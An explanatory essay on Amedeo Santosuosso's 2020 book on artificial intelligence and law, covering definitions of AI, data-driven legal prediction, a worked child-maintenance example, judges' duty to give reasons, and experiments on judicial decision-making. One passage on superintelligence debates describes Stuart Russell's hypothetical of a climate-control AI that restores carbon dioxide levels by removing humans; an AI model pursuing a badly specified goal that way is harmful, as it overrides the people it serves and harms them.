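# Amedeo Santosuosso's Intelligenza artificiale e diritto (2020) and its case for AI as an opportunity for law

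## What is the book, and what does it mean by artificial intelligence?

*Intelligenza artificiale e diritto* ("Artificial intelligence and law") is a 2020 book by the Italian jurist and former judge Amedeo Santosuosso. Its subtitle, *Perché le tecnologie di IA sono una grande opportunità per il diritto*, gives its thesis that AI technologies are a great opportunity for law. Scholars of AI and law study both how law should regulate AI and how lawyers and courts can use it. Santosuosso writes mostly about its use, especially by judges. He asks what changes when a court can draw on software that finds patterns in thousands of past decisions, and whether a judge who relies on it can still give proper reasons.

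Mondadori Università, an academic imprint, published the book. Santosuosso writes for fellow jurists ("noi giuristi", or "we jurists"), but the subject also interested people outside law. Università di Pisa's *Seminario "Intelligenza artificiale e diritto"* (2020), the notice for a June 2020 online seminar on the book, lists a professor of information processing and a professor of comparative public law among the speakers.

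This account relies mainly on two shorter open-access texts by Santosuosso that contain much of the book's argument. He drew the essay *Questioni definitorie* (2020) from the book's Introduction and chapter 1 for a forum on AI and law in the *BioLaw Journal*. A longer article, *Intelligenza artificiale, conoscenze neuroscientifiche e decisioni giuridiche* (2021), uses pages 8–13, 21–25 and 96–120 of the book and goes on from definitions to judicial decisions.

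Santosuosso published the book after a career as a judge that ran from 1978 to 2019, according to his university profile, IUSS Pavia's *Amedeo Santosuosso*. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) lists four years at the juvenile court in Milan, twenty-two as a labour judge, and then the Milan Court of Appeal, where he presided over the First Civil Chamber from 2014 until February 2019. From 2015 to 2017 he also coordinated Justech, a Ministry of Justice pilot project on information technology in the courts.

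Alongside this work, he taught a course on law, science and new technologies at the University of Pavia from 2004. Until 2010 the course was called "Law and life sciences", which fits his earlier books on genetics, the refusal of medical treatment and the legal status of the body. From 2012 he also taught at IUSS, the city's school for advanced studies, where he became a professor of philosophy of law in 2022. IUSS Pavia credits him with a "molecular vision of law", in which technology in turn affects the law that regulates it.

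### Machine learning and deep learning

Machine learning covers methods by which a program derives patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. For example, a programmer building software to forecast the outcome of dismissal cases could write the rules by hand, such as predicting a win for the worker if the employer gave no written notice. With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies many past judgments and their outcomes, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its forecasts match the known outcomes as closely as possible. If written notice is linked to outcomes in those judgments, the numbers come to reflect that without anyone writing a rule for it. They will just as readily reflect a pattern that comes only from how the judgments happened to be collected.

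Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, whose internal steps are hard for people to follow. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a non-linear transformation to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Santosuosso explains that the effect of changing one input can therefore depend on the values of the others, so no single path leads from input to output. He credits deep networks with the advances of the 2010s in face recognition, computer vision for cars and trucks, and the board game Go, where a program beat the world champion.

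### Why he calls the word "intelligence" a small abuse

Santosuosso writes that AI has no universally accepted meaning, and that people in education, research, industry and the media speak of it in ways that differ more than they agree. His best example is the scientific publisher Elsevier, which reported that AI publications rose from 10,000 to 60,000 between 1998 and 2017. Elsevier had such trouble defining the field that it used AI techniques to look for a common pattern in the literature. The tools also change constantly, and some of what advanced the field, such as the internet, came from outside it.

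Santosuosso does find broad agreement on one limit of AI, which is that machines do not understand what they are doing. He cites the Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose, who in a 2018 interview praised the calculating power of AI systems and their usefulness in design, but distinguished between acting on experience and understanding the action. Experience is enough for a machine to beat the best human player at Go, but that does not show that the machine knows what a game is or why its moves work. In the article, Santosuosso also cites the physicist Marc Mézard, a specialist in neural networks, who argues that such machines are not intelligent, since they can neither build a representation of the world nor start a creative process.

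To explain what people mean when they call someone intelligent, Santosuosso describes two of his students. A physics student at IUSS answered his questions about law much better than the law students did, and a medical graduate went on to write a law thesis on whether artificial entities could be conscious. Both could apply knowledge across fields, sometimes in unexpected ways. AI researchers call the ability to perform well across unrelated fields general-purpose intelligence. Santosuosso writes that the founders of AI had aimed at it in the 1950s, but no machine in the world had it in 2020. The technology called AI at the time was computing power, broad and sometimes sophisticated, but confined to separate sectors.

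Santosuosso concludes that calling machines intelligent is "a (small?) abuse", a game of labels, until they acquire general ability. He jokes that the discussion could stop there, since nobody can define what does not exist.

This argument uses two tests, understanding (Penrose's test) and generality (which the students illustrate). Santosuosso does not distinguish them, but a system could pass one and fail the other. A program might work well in many fields without understanding what it does, and a chess master may understand chess deeply but little else. The difference matters a good deal now, though it hardly mattered in 2020, when, on his account, machines failed both tests.

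### Octopuses and Dartmouth

After calling the word an abuse, Santosuosso accepts it for the sake of argument and asks why machines should do exactly what humans do. He sees no reason beyond an irrepressible tendency to anthropomorphise. He grants that human intelligence is extraordinary, but points out that nature offers other kinds. An octopus's intelligence, for example, is spread through its body rather than gathered in one centre as in humans.

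He traces the habit to the beginning of the field. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester asked for ten people and two months in their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth seminar, where the term "artificial intelligence" originated. They started from the conjecture that a person could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Santosuosso finds this a little naive. He regards the European Union's Human Brain Project, which set out to reproduce brain activity in a computer, as a late development of the same idea, made possible by faster machines.

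He also objects that people who model machines on humans must first assume some picture of what humans are like, and that picture may be poor. He points to the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which distinguishes "human" from "rational" behaviour and then has to explain that it is not calling humans mad. He thinks this distinction reflects a narrow idea of rationality that ignores decades of neuroscience on the role of emotions in thinking.

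The criticism is fair, but it also counts against his own conclusion, a few paragraphs earlier, that machines should not be called intelligent because they lack a quality he called typically human. If an octopus can be called intelligent for a different sort of ability, a Go program might be too, and the only "small abuse" would be expecting machine intelligence to resemble ours. Santosuosso concedes that the questions have "a certain circularity" and leaves the definition open.

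The article also objects to the word "artificial". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li says there is nothing artificial about AI, since people inspire it, make it and feel its effects. Santosuosso agrees and points out that nobody speaks of artificial electricity or artificial printing. He prefers "machine intelligence" or, more exactly, the computational capacity of machines.

### Three ways of building it

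AI is hard to define partly because researchers build it in different ways. In the logicist approach, a system receives information about the world as formulas, combines it with what it already knows, and deduces which actions will achieve its goals. This works for limited problems, but over wide areas of cognition the calculations become so complex that it is hard to see how such reasoning could guide a hawk diving at running prey, an example Santosuosso borrows. Other researchers keep explicit symbols, such as networks of labelled concepts, but do not treat thinking as formal deduction. Connectionist researchers use neural networks, which store knowledge in numerical weights rather than as explicit statements in the program.

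These schools start from different premises and have coexisted since the early days of AI. Santosuosso is interested in how engineers now combine them, as in DeepQA, the architecture of IBM's question-answering system Watson, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. He writes that anyone who wants a device that works well at reasonable cost uses every technique available, and that the revived research on human-level AI uses the same mixture.

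Santosuosso finds in AI research an openness that the traditional disciplines lack. He asks whether law, his own profession, could also combine such different methods, even when a neural network's result is hard to explain. Many of his colleagues would say no, because a judge must explain a decision. His point is sound as an account of engineering practice, but as an argument about law it is so far only an analogy. An engineer can accept a part because it works, but a court also owes the losing party an explanation.

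### Against the alarm

Santosuosso is dismissive of forecasts of catastrophe. He disputes the claim that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field, might be the last event in human history. He takes the claim from a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and answers it with a newspaper essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

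The dispute is about whether great ability can exist without human judgment. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) describes Russell's worry about a machine with the wrong objective. A climate-control system told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, for example, might do so by removing humans. Mitchell replies that this picture is incoherent because it combines the flexibility of a human mind with the speed and precision of a computer but leaves out common sense. Human intelligence, Mitchell argues, is strongly integrated, and its emotions, desires and sense of self cannot easily be separated from the rest. A machine with general intelligence would therefore acquire its goals along with values and social judgment, by living in human society. Even the apparent defects of human thought may be part of what makes it general.

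Mitchell admits to having no proof of this conjecture about minds. If it is wrong, Russell's argument still holds, because it requires only a machine that is very capable and badly instructed. Russell argued directly against the dismissive experts in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his book *Human Compatible*. Between the two passages he quotes from Mitchell, Santosuosso omits her prediction that generally intelligent AI will take "many decades, if not centuries".

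Santosuosso (2021) offered his own alternative a year after the book, in *About coevolution of humans and intelligent machines*. He predicts that machines "will not destroy humanity" and that people will evolve together with them and control them through social, ethical and legal rules. He builds on niche construction theory, the view in biology that organisms change their environment, which then acts on them. His main example is industrial robots, which factories once kept in separate areas for safety but which now work beside people. The theory gives good reason to expect people and machines to influence each other, but much less reason to expect the rules to hold, which is what Russell doubts. In this paper he also uses "intelligent machines" as his ordinary term for entities that work intelligently within the limits of their AI components, and he no longer raises the complaint about labels.

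### The premise in 2026

The claim that no machine has general-purpose intelligence was reasonable in 2020 but no longer holds. General-purpose language models now write software, translate, and answer questions about law and medicine. In July 2025, models of this kind from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems.

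One kind of program, then, handles law, medicine and mathematics, which is the movement between fields that Santosuosso admired in his students. No model does everything well, but neither did the physicist who was good at law. Santosuosso wrote that people would be entitled to speak of AI once such advances arrived, so by his own standard the term is no longer a "small abuse". Mitchell's forecast of "many decades" was also wrong, unless general intelligence must by definition include emotions and a self. Following the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, Santosuosso also wrongly expected that decisive steps towards general AI would have to wait for a better understanding of human cognition. Greene's test case was how a mind tells "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". Language models now handle such sentences routinely, and their developers achieved this with larger networks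 and more data, without first settling how brains do it.

Mézard's denial of creativity looks weaker now that a model can write a proof for an Olympiad problem new to it. "Acting on experience" suits a program that has played millions of games of Go, but it is an odd description of writing such a proof. Whether the model understands the proof is a separate question. Penrose has long tied understanding to consciousness, and for anyone who shares that view, no output, however original, can settle the question. Others count a system as understanding an idea if it can apply the idea in new settings, explain it and catch mistakes in its use, and by that standard the evidence is now strong. More theorems will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what understanding is. Santosuosso's case for using AI in court does not depend on the answer, because he wants the machine to find patterns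 that judges miss and the judge to supply the reasons.

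## How do data-driven systems change legal reasoning and the use of legal sources?

Researchers in AI and law spent decades trying to write legal rules as logic, so that a computer could deduce the answer to a case. Data-driven systems instead look for patterns in past judgments. Santosuosso thinks this approach changes the logic of legal decisions in an important way, and he begins by asking how far logic describes legal reasoning.

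### Why law is more than deduction

In the deductive approach, a programmer translates a statute into formal rules and the facts of a case into formal statements, and the computer checks whether a conclusion follows. Researchers did this with the British Nationality Act in the 1980s. One of their rules made a person a citizen if born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force to a parent who met certain conditions. Prakken and Sartor (2015), in *Law and Logic*, a review of logical methods in law, report that rule-based systems have greatly reduced errors in handling benefit claims, where officials often do not know all the rules or cannot cope with their complicated conditions. Sartor, in *Argumentation in AI and law*, cites taxation as another field with a large set of undisputed rules.

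Prakken and Sartor nevertheless find it too simple to treat law as a set of axioms. Laws have social purposes, and a court may have to override a rule that works against those purposes. Legislators cannot foresee every situation, so they use general terms such as "duty of care" and leave others to interpret them. The parties to a case also have opposing interests, and each argues for the interpretation that suits it. Deduction comes mainly at the end, once the court has decided what happened and which legal concepts apply. Establishing the facts often involves probability, and classifying them involves analogy, precedent and the balancing of interests.

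Even the final step has to allow for exceptions, so it calls for defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. In Santosuosso's example, a classic in AI, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety can fly, then drops the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Ordinary deductive logic does not permit this, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when premises are added.

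A legal example from Prakken and Sartor has the same structure. An offer and an acceptance create a binding contract, unless the person who accepted was insane at the time. They write this as three rules, here in words:

- Rule 1: if there is an offer and an acceptance, and nothing shows an exception to rule 1, there is a binding contract.
- Rule 2: if the person accepting was insane, there is an exception to rule 1.
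- Rule 3: if the person accepting was insane, there is no binding contract.

Given only the offer and the acceptance, the computer concludes that the contract is binding. If someone adds evidence of insanity, rule 2 blocks that conclusion and rule 3 yields the opposite one, without any change to rule 1. Supporters of strict deduction would instead add "and the person was not insane" to rule 1. That also works, but as Sartor explains, they then have to revise every affected rule whenever a new exception arises, and the formal version moves further from the wording of the law.

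Exceptions of this kind are easier to handle because the answer still follows from the rules as written. Prakken and Sartor see a harder problem in the gap between general legal language and the details of a case. A customer with early dementia might understand the price of a contract but not how long it lasts, and no list of exceptions settles whether that counts as insanity. Lawyers look to earlier cases for help with such questions, and a system that has processed thousands of cases might also help.

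### Coke, Holmes and prediction

Santosuosso connects the dispute about logic with two older traditions, one rationalist and one pragmatist. The seventeenth-century English judge Sir Edward Coke wrote that "reason is the life of the law". Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the US Supreme Court, replied at the start of *The Common Law* (1881) that "the life of the law has not been logic" but experience. Both men worked in the common law, where courts build much of the law through precedent, while civil-law countries such as Italy rely mainly on codes. Santosuosso thinks the divide between rationalists and pragmatists, which exists within both systems, is in some ways more important than the better-known divide between common law and civil law.

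The contrast is a little too neat, since Coke meant a trained reason that lawyers acquire through long study and experience, which is quite different from deduction. Holmes is still a natural precursor of data-driven law, because "The Path of the Law" (1897) described law as a prediction of what the courts will do. *On the Path to AI* (2020), whose title adapts his, compares his effect on legal thought with computing's turn towards prediction from large datasets.

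Santosuosso is more careful about such parallels. A few months after the book, he and Giulia Pinotti, his colleague at the University of Pavia, published *Bottleneck or Crossroad?* (2020), a paper on legal prediction. They accept that prediction is central to law in Holmes's tradition but find no good reason to match the schools of legal thought directly to those of AI research. There is also a practical difference, because a lawyer can use a forecast to tell a client what the court will probably do, while a judge who consults it learns what other judges have tended to do and still has to decide whether they were right.

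### Data, evidence and rules

Santosuosso places present-day decisions on a scale from rules through statistical reasoning to machine learning. Rules and machine learning often coexist in practice, but he does not think they simply complement each other, because they rest on different assumptions. He also clarifies some easily confused terms.

Santosuosso treats data-driven decision-making as a different way of reasoning. He rejects the idea that "data-driven" means "evidence-based", which would imply that other decisions are arbitrary. A judge who sets child maintenance after reading both parents' payslips relies on evidence without using an algorithm. A data-driven figure also depends on patterns in other families' cases.

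Rule-based decisions are only a subset of legal ones, a point Santosuosso takes from *Playing by the Rules* (1991) by the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. In this strict sense, a decision is rule-based only if it applies a written and clearly defined rule. A court that decides where a child should live according to the child's "best interest" is applying a standard laid down in law, so its decision is legal. But the standard does not define what is best, so the judge supplies most of its content. Santosuosso says the same of decisions in equity and of criminal sentences, where any number of factors may count.

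If much of what judges do was never rule-based in Schauer's sense, a data-driven system is often used where judges were already using discretion, so it differs less from traditional legal practice than it first appears. Legal realists go further and doubt that rules guide even the decisions that cite them.

The contrast between forward and inverse modelling comes from the American legal scholar Daniel Martin Katz. In forward modelling, the researcher starts with a causal model and tests it against data, ideally in a randomised trial. In inverse modelling, which Katz (2013) calls "the heart of machine learning", the program builds the model from the data. A developer looks for the features of past cases, and the weights, that best predict the next one, and may never find out why they do. Santosuosso says this reverses the usual order of hypothesis and test, since the analysis produces a possible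 model that people then have to test.

Testing these models is essential. Katz describes a model of American securities-fraud suits that its developers fitted to 899 cases and then tried on 299 others. In a harder test, they held back the 286 cases filed in the last two years of the data, and the model still performed well. Katz warns that a model built on the past becomes less reliable when conditions change quickly, and that it is hard to say how much of the past is still useful.

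A model can pass such tests and still rely on an irrelevant feature. Santosuosso quotes a warning from Kevin Ashley's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Analytics* (2017) that a feature may correlate with certain outcomes only by coincidence, or because of how someone selected the cases. The resulting rules may predict accurately but make no sense to a lawyer, because they do not draw on legal expertise.

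Santosuosso concludes that data-driven and rule-based decisions each have a typical weakness. Data-driven decisions depend on the quality of the data and on how people analyse and interpret them, and a systematic error at any stage can distort the result. In rule-based decisions, compliance guarantees only that someone followed the rules, which may have been bad or inefficient. He is right about that, but he gives rules too little credit. Even a mediocre rule lets people work out their legal position in advance, and it limits what any one judge can do to them.

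### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer trains a system on 2,000 past judgments about child maintenance, and the system suggests €450 a month for a new family.

The developer first turns each judgment into a row of data with the parents' incomes, the child's age, the number of nights spent with the paying parent and the sum the court awarded. The program then fits a weight to each feature. For a very simple model, the calculation for the new family might then look like this:

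| Feature | This family | Weight | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | – | – | €60 |
| Paying parent's monthly income | €2,200 | +€0.20 per euro | +€440 |
| Other parent's monthly income | €1,400 | −€0.05 per euro | −€70 |
| Child's age | 8 | +€10 per year | +€80 |
| Nights per month with the paying parent | 6 | −€10 per night | −€60 |
| Suggested maintenance | | | €450 |

The 20 cents per euro is the weight that, together with the others, best fits what courts awarded in the 2,000 cases. No legislator or judge chose it. The €450 is therefore an estimate of what courts have usually ordered for similar families, which may differ from what this child needs. A deep neural network could find more complicated patterns in the same data, but it would not produce a readable table.

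Parliament could instead write a rule that a parent owes 20% of monthly income for one child, reduced by a tenth if the child spends at least six nights a month with that parent. The sum is then €440 minus €44, or €396. Both parents can check it with a calculator, and if they think 20% is unfair, they know Parliament is responsible. The rule will also give €396 for a child with expensive medical needs unless it includes an exception. Italian law lies between the two methods. The civil code lists factors for the judge to consider, such as the child's needs and both parents' means, but gives no formula.

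Suppose the data also record which court decided each case, and one court sent in only its bitterly contested cases, in which the sums were high, while the others sent in all of theirs. The program might add €80 for that court and suggest €530 for the same family there, even if the court's ordinary awards are no higher than those of other courts. This is Ashley's biased selection. Testing the model on more judgments from the same collection would not expose the problem, because they would have the same bias. Such a test is much better at catching coincidences, like a link between high awards and case numbers ending in seven, because these seldom recur in new cases. To find the biased selection, someone has to ask how the judgments got into the database.

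### Judgments as data

Ashley calls turning judgments into data a bottleneck because human experts have had to read the texts and put the relevant parts into a form that programs can use. Santosuosso and Pinotti use the metaphor in their title and argue that the bottleneck is also a crossroad, where people who annotate judgments bring in assumptions about what law is. For example, an annotator who labels one paragraph "facts" and another "reasons" has already interpreted the judgment, and any bias in the labels passes into the model.

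COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law, traces the use of machine learning to predict judgments back to 1974. Santosuosso and Pinotti divide recent studies by the material they use. A 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights used the text of judgments and predicted with 79% accuracy whether the court had found a violation. The court's rules require a fixed layout for its judgments, which made their parts easy to separate. However, the program used the court's own published account of each case, and a court that knows the outcome may describe the facts in a way that fits it. The researchers had to assume that the papers filed in a pending case would be similar enough to these accounts.

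Other researchers rely on metadata, meaning information about a case rather than its wording. Katz and two colleagues used a database with up to 240 variables per case to predict whether the US Supreme Court would affirm or reverse a decision. Their predictions were correct about 70% of the time across nearly two centuries of cases. Experts had coded that database by hand, so the method still depended on manual work. Ashley also points out that some of the most convenient variables, such as a judge's name, have nothing to do with who deserves to win.

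One team tried to summarize legal decisions without manual annotation. The researchers took 112 decisions on American veterans' claims for post-traumatic stress disorder and had a program select the sentences that best predicted the outcome, hoping these would make a good summary. Only about half the summaries contained the minimum information a lawyer would need, so the words that best predict a result evidently do not always explain it.

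Software can process uniform judgments more easily, which gives courts a new reason to standardise how they write. Santosuosso and Pinotti welcome the drafting guidelines that Italian judges and lawyers agreed in 2018, which were meant to improve clarity but would also help the software. They also hold that the test that matters for legal prediction is how well it works in the lower courts, where judges and lawyers do most of their work. Prominent studies, however, have mostly used the decisions of a few famous courts.

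Santosuosso hopes that data-driven systems will give us "the invisible made visible". Collections of judgments contain patterns that jurists miss, either because there is too much to read or because human biases get in the way. He writes that an automatic system will have different biases from ours. His point about volume is persuasive, since nobody can hold 2,000 maintenance cases in mind at once, but he is too hopeful about bias. A program that fits its weights to human decisions will reproduce the biases in them as faithfully as any other pattern.

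The legal status of such a pattern is also unclear. Suppose the 2,000 judgments showed that parents who work night shifts pay less, although no judge ever gave that as a reason. Santosuosso and Pinotti ask whether the algorithm discovered a pattern already in the archive or created it. If the algorithm created it, they write, then the jurist who works on the result is a lawmaker, perhaps jointly with the machine. They play down the difficulty by comparing the machine to a professor who invents a legal theory, which in effect becomes law if lawyers and judges find it useful and adopt it.

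COHUBICOL's *Sources of law* gives a reason to doubt the idea of discovery. It defines legal sources as constituting the law, rather than containing information about it, because they decide what counts as law. On that definition, a pattern across many judgments would be a fact about courts and would bind nobody until a court adopted it. A professor's theory does not bind anyone either, but the professor offers arguments that others can examine. The night-shift pattern comes with no arguments, so someone would have to find out whether there is a good reason behind it.

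### A "molecular" conception of law

Santosuosso ends his 2020 essay by asking whether law should start work on a "molecular" conception of legal phenomena, one that is "relativist, pluralist and polycentric" and always changing. "Polycentric" suggests that law comes from many centres rather than from one legislator. He raises the question because he admires AI researchers, who combine logic, symbols and neural networks without insisting on a single theory.

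The paper with Pinotti gives some support to the pluralist part. Santosuosso and Pinotti point out that the 193 member states of the United Nations each have their own legislature and courts, and that European Union law exists in many language versions, none of which officially counts as a translation. Some contracts are now written directly in computer code. They complain that studies of AI and law describe only a small part of this variety and seldom deal with law in more than one language.

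This shows that law is plural, but it is not a theory of how the parts fit together. In the essay, Santosuosso poses the question without answering it. In the 2021 article, he does not use the word "molecular", but he describes a judge's written reasons as one step in a larger flow of information and refers readers to the book for an orderly account of his view of law. He does not say in any of these shorter texts what the molecules are or how they combine. A pluralist conception would also need a way to decide which source prevails when two conflict. The logical models that Prakken and Sartor review do this by setting priorities, such as preferring the more recent or the more specific rule, and some allow the parties to argue about which priority should prevail.

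## Can a judge rely on an opaque system and still give proper reasons?

Article 111 of the Italian Constitution requires judges to give reasons for their decisions. The losing party can learn from the reasons why they lost, and a higher court can use them to check whether the decision was lawful. Santosuosso's 2020 essay left open whether a judge who uses a neural network can meet this duty. In the 2021 article, he says a judge can.

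Santosuosso calls this perhaps the most delicate point in fitting AI to legal principles. Some jurists would keep a system out of court if it stopped the judge from explaining every step of the decision. He finds their worry understandable, but he speaks of "explainability anxiety" (*ansia da spiegabilità*) and thinks it depends on a mistaken idea of what judges write.

### The argument in six steps

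1. Critics say that a judge may use an AI system only if someone can explain every step of the resulting decision.
2. To be fair, they have to compare AI-assisted decisions with the way judges decide now, and not with an ideal.
3. Judges now write reasons to justify a decision after reaching it. No law asks them for a record of how they reached it.
4. Reasons are therefore proper if they justify the decision in law, wherever the idea for it came from.
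5. A judge can take a result from an opaque system, adopt it, and justify it in ordinary legal terms.
6. So a judge can rely on an opaque system and still give proper reasons.

Santosuosso does not state step 4 outright, but the conclusion depends on it.

In support of step 2, he quotes Seif's *AI doesn't need to be fully interpretable* (2018). Seif writes that people who get a maths problem wrong can find and correct the faulty line, and that they manage well enough even though nobody knows how the brain produced the error. But Seif was writing about fields such as health care and finance, and a bank, unlike a judge, has no constitutional duty to justify each decision to the person it affects.

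### Reasons as a defence written afterwards

The idea that a judge's reasons are not a record of how the judge reached the decision is much older than AI. In 1954 the Italian jurist Piero Calamandrei called them the "apologia", or defence, that a judge works out after the decision. Santosuosso links this to the distinction between discovery and justification. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but other chemists will accept it only if experiments support it. Similarly, the argument a judge builds for a solution is separate from how the judge arrived at it.

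Italian courts often issue a ruling before writing the reasons for it. A criminal court that cannot write its reasons at once has fifteen days after the verdict to do so, and can give itself longer in complex cases. In labour cases, the judge can read out the ruling and file the reasons later. In the meantime, the judge may realise that some fact deserves much more or less weight, and justify the ruling with different reasoning than first planned. The judge does not mention this change in the published reasons, and Santosuosso thinks it is right to leave it out.

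This shows that judges write their reasons after they decide, but it does not show that any sound legal argument is enough to justify the decision. A judge could use those fifteen days to write down the grounds that actually convinced them, leaving out only the false starts. Those reasons would be sincere, though not a complete record. Santosuosso seems to want something similar, because he says that judges must make the system's result their own before they justify it. If so, step 4 is too permissive and should also require that the judge believe the argument.

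Santosuosso calls his position "moderate realism". Legal realists hold that rules often justify decisions that judges reached on other grounds, such as politics or emotion, while formalists hold that the rules determine the decision. Realism never gained much recognition in Italy, and he thinks the debate there about reasons has suffered for it. He agrees with the realists that the search for a solution is untidy and that the judgment does not report it. His realism is moderate because he still expects the judge to turn this material into a text with the "logical or 'quasi-logical'" rationality described by the legal philosopher Patrizia Borsellino. On this view, a judge who can find no legal argument for the machine's result has to drop it.

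### New black boxes and old ones

Some jurists answer that relying on a black box spoils a decision, however well the judge defends it. Santosuosso replies first that machine-learning systems are not strictly black boxes, since anyone with access can inspect what happens between input and output. No person could follow all the operations together, but he regards this as a practical difficulty, such as the cost of reconstructing them, rather than a mystery. He adds that the human is the black box in vision research, where engineers train machines to imitate people using only people's inputs and outputs.

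In a note, Santosuosso lists tools that make such systems easier to interpret. One of them, LIME, explains a single output after the system has produced it. For the maintenance system, it would make many small changes to the family's details, record how the suggested sum changed, and fit a simple formula that holds for similar families. The formula serves as a justification for the output, but it is separate from the network and simpler, so it may misdescribe what the network did.

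He is right that the numbers are there to inspect. But a parent who received a million weights could not tell from them whether the system had treated the child's age sensibly, and the company that made the system might withhold them as a trade secret.

His second reply is that law and society already live with black boxes, and his first example is again trade secrets. He mentions the formula for Coca-Cola and the proprietary software that American judges use to assess the risk of reoffending. Italian courts do not publish dissenting opinions, so outsiders cannot trace a disagreement within a panel. Some of the science in expert reports is just as hard to follow. And some judges rely on a ruling of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, after reading only the outcome or headnote, without looking at the facts of the case.

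These examples vary in strength. Santosuosso himself attributes the headnote habit to inertia, so it is hardly a standard to aim for. The American software is an instance of the problem under discussion. The secrecy of panels is his best example, since the law accepts it deliberately and it helps protect judges from outside pressure, but a panel must still give its own reasons. He also cites the Boeing 737 Max disasters as evidence that black boxes exist in aviation. That comparison is uncomfortable, because Boeing's pilot manuals at first did not mention the software that pushed the planes' noses down.

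### What the judge would write about the €450

In the invented maintenance case, a system trained on 2,000 judgments suggested €450 a month. The judge cannot write "€450, because the system suggests it", since the sum that courts usually order is not one of the factors in the civil code. Those factors include the child's needs, the parents' means, the standard of living the child had when the parents lived together, the time the child spends with each parent, and the value of the housework and care each parent provides.

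The judge might therefore write that rent, food, school and clothes for this child come to €800 a month. The paying parent earns €2,200 and the other parent €1,400, so the paying parent should bear 61% of the €800, or €489. This parent already spends about €40 a month on the child during their six nights together, which leaves €449, and the judge rounds it to €450.

Either parent can dispute any of these statements, and an appeal court can check them. The judgment does not mention the system. Santosuosso does not consider this an omission, because judges have never had to state what first suggested a sum to them. If the judge's own calculation had come to €380, the difference would have been a reason to recheck both figures. Prompting such checks is probably the best use of the system.

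### What moved the judges, and what they wrote

Experiments with judges support the claim that written reasons can leave out what influenced a decision. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), the law professors Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, the most senior officer in a neighbouring country's army, had sent ammunition, fuel and other help to an armed group that he knew was attacking civilians. The judges had to decide whether this amounted to aiding and abetting, or whether the offence also required him to have "specifically directed" his help at the crimes.

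The experimenters randomly varied the defendant and the precedent each judge read about. Some judges read about a Serb nationalist who had told the trial court he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Others read about a Croat who had expressed deep regret and later worked for reconciliation. These differences had no bearing on guilt. Separately, each judge received an earlier appeal decision that either included specific direction in its definition of the crime or expressly rejected it, though neither decision settled the case.

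The judges' individual decisions, printed in Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix*, add up as follows:

| What the judge received | Judges | Upheld the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Precedent helping the defence | 14 | 9 (64%) |
| Precedent helping the prosecution | 18 | 11 (61%) |

The choice of defendant made a difference of 45 percentage points, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted the reverse. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong decision, since the reasons they gave support the opposite one, but the gap is still about 40 points after correcting these.

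In their reasons, the judges wrote about the statute, the precedent and policy. One mentioned the Croat's remorse, but only to dismiss it. Some legal arguments could support either side. One judge rejected the precedent that helped the defence because it was dicta, meaning remarks the earlier court did not need for its result. Another, given the precedent that helped the prosecution, accepted that it was dicta and proposed turning it into law. Both positions are respectable, and nobody reading either set of reasons could tell whether the defendant's character had played a part. The effect appears only when researchers compare groups of judges.

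The 45 points probably overstate the usual effect. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, including France and Germany, whose codified legal systems are closer to Italy's. The gap between defendants shrank to nine points and the effect of precedent was five or six, both small enough to be due to chance. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. Law can still matter where a precedent directly applies. Spamann and colleagues point out that every US court has followed the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, and their own results apply to open questions, which no precedent directly settles.

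So there is good evidence for step 3. Step 4, however, is a claim about what the law should accept, and a critic can read the same results as proof that judges' reasons are already less honest than they should be.

### A language model in the judge's place

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes case to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of the result for the federal judges. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), reports that they also asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to take sympathy into account. Its answers still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant, and Posner and Saran call it a formalist judge. The 91 American law students in Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments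 of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) decided the case in much the same way.

Posner and Saran suspect that experienced judges are right to depart from the rules at times, which would make the model's consistency a weakness. They may be right about some departures, but this one is hard to defend, because a man's offensive opinions do not make him guilty of aiding a war crime.

GPT-4o was reading legal arguments, whereas the systems Santosuosso has in mind learn from the outcomes of past cases. For a program trained on the 32 federal judges' decisions, the defendant's identity would be a much better predictor than the precedent. The program would then recommend harsher treatment for unsympathetic defendants, and a judge who followed it could write reasons as respectable as those in the appendix.

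Neither experiment tested how far judges would follow advice from a machine. In the seven-country study, the instructions for setting a prison sentence included an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, chosen at random. Judges who saw a higher number tended to choose longer sentences, although the link was weak. That number carried no information about the case, whereas a sum from a system trained on thousands of judgments looks like evidence and could well influence judges more.

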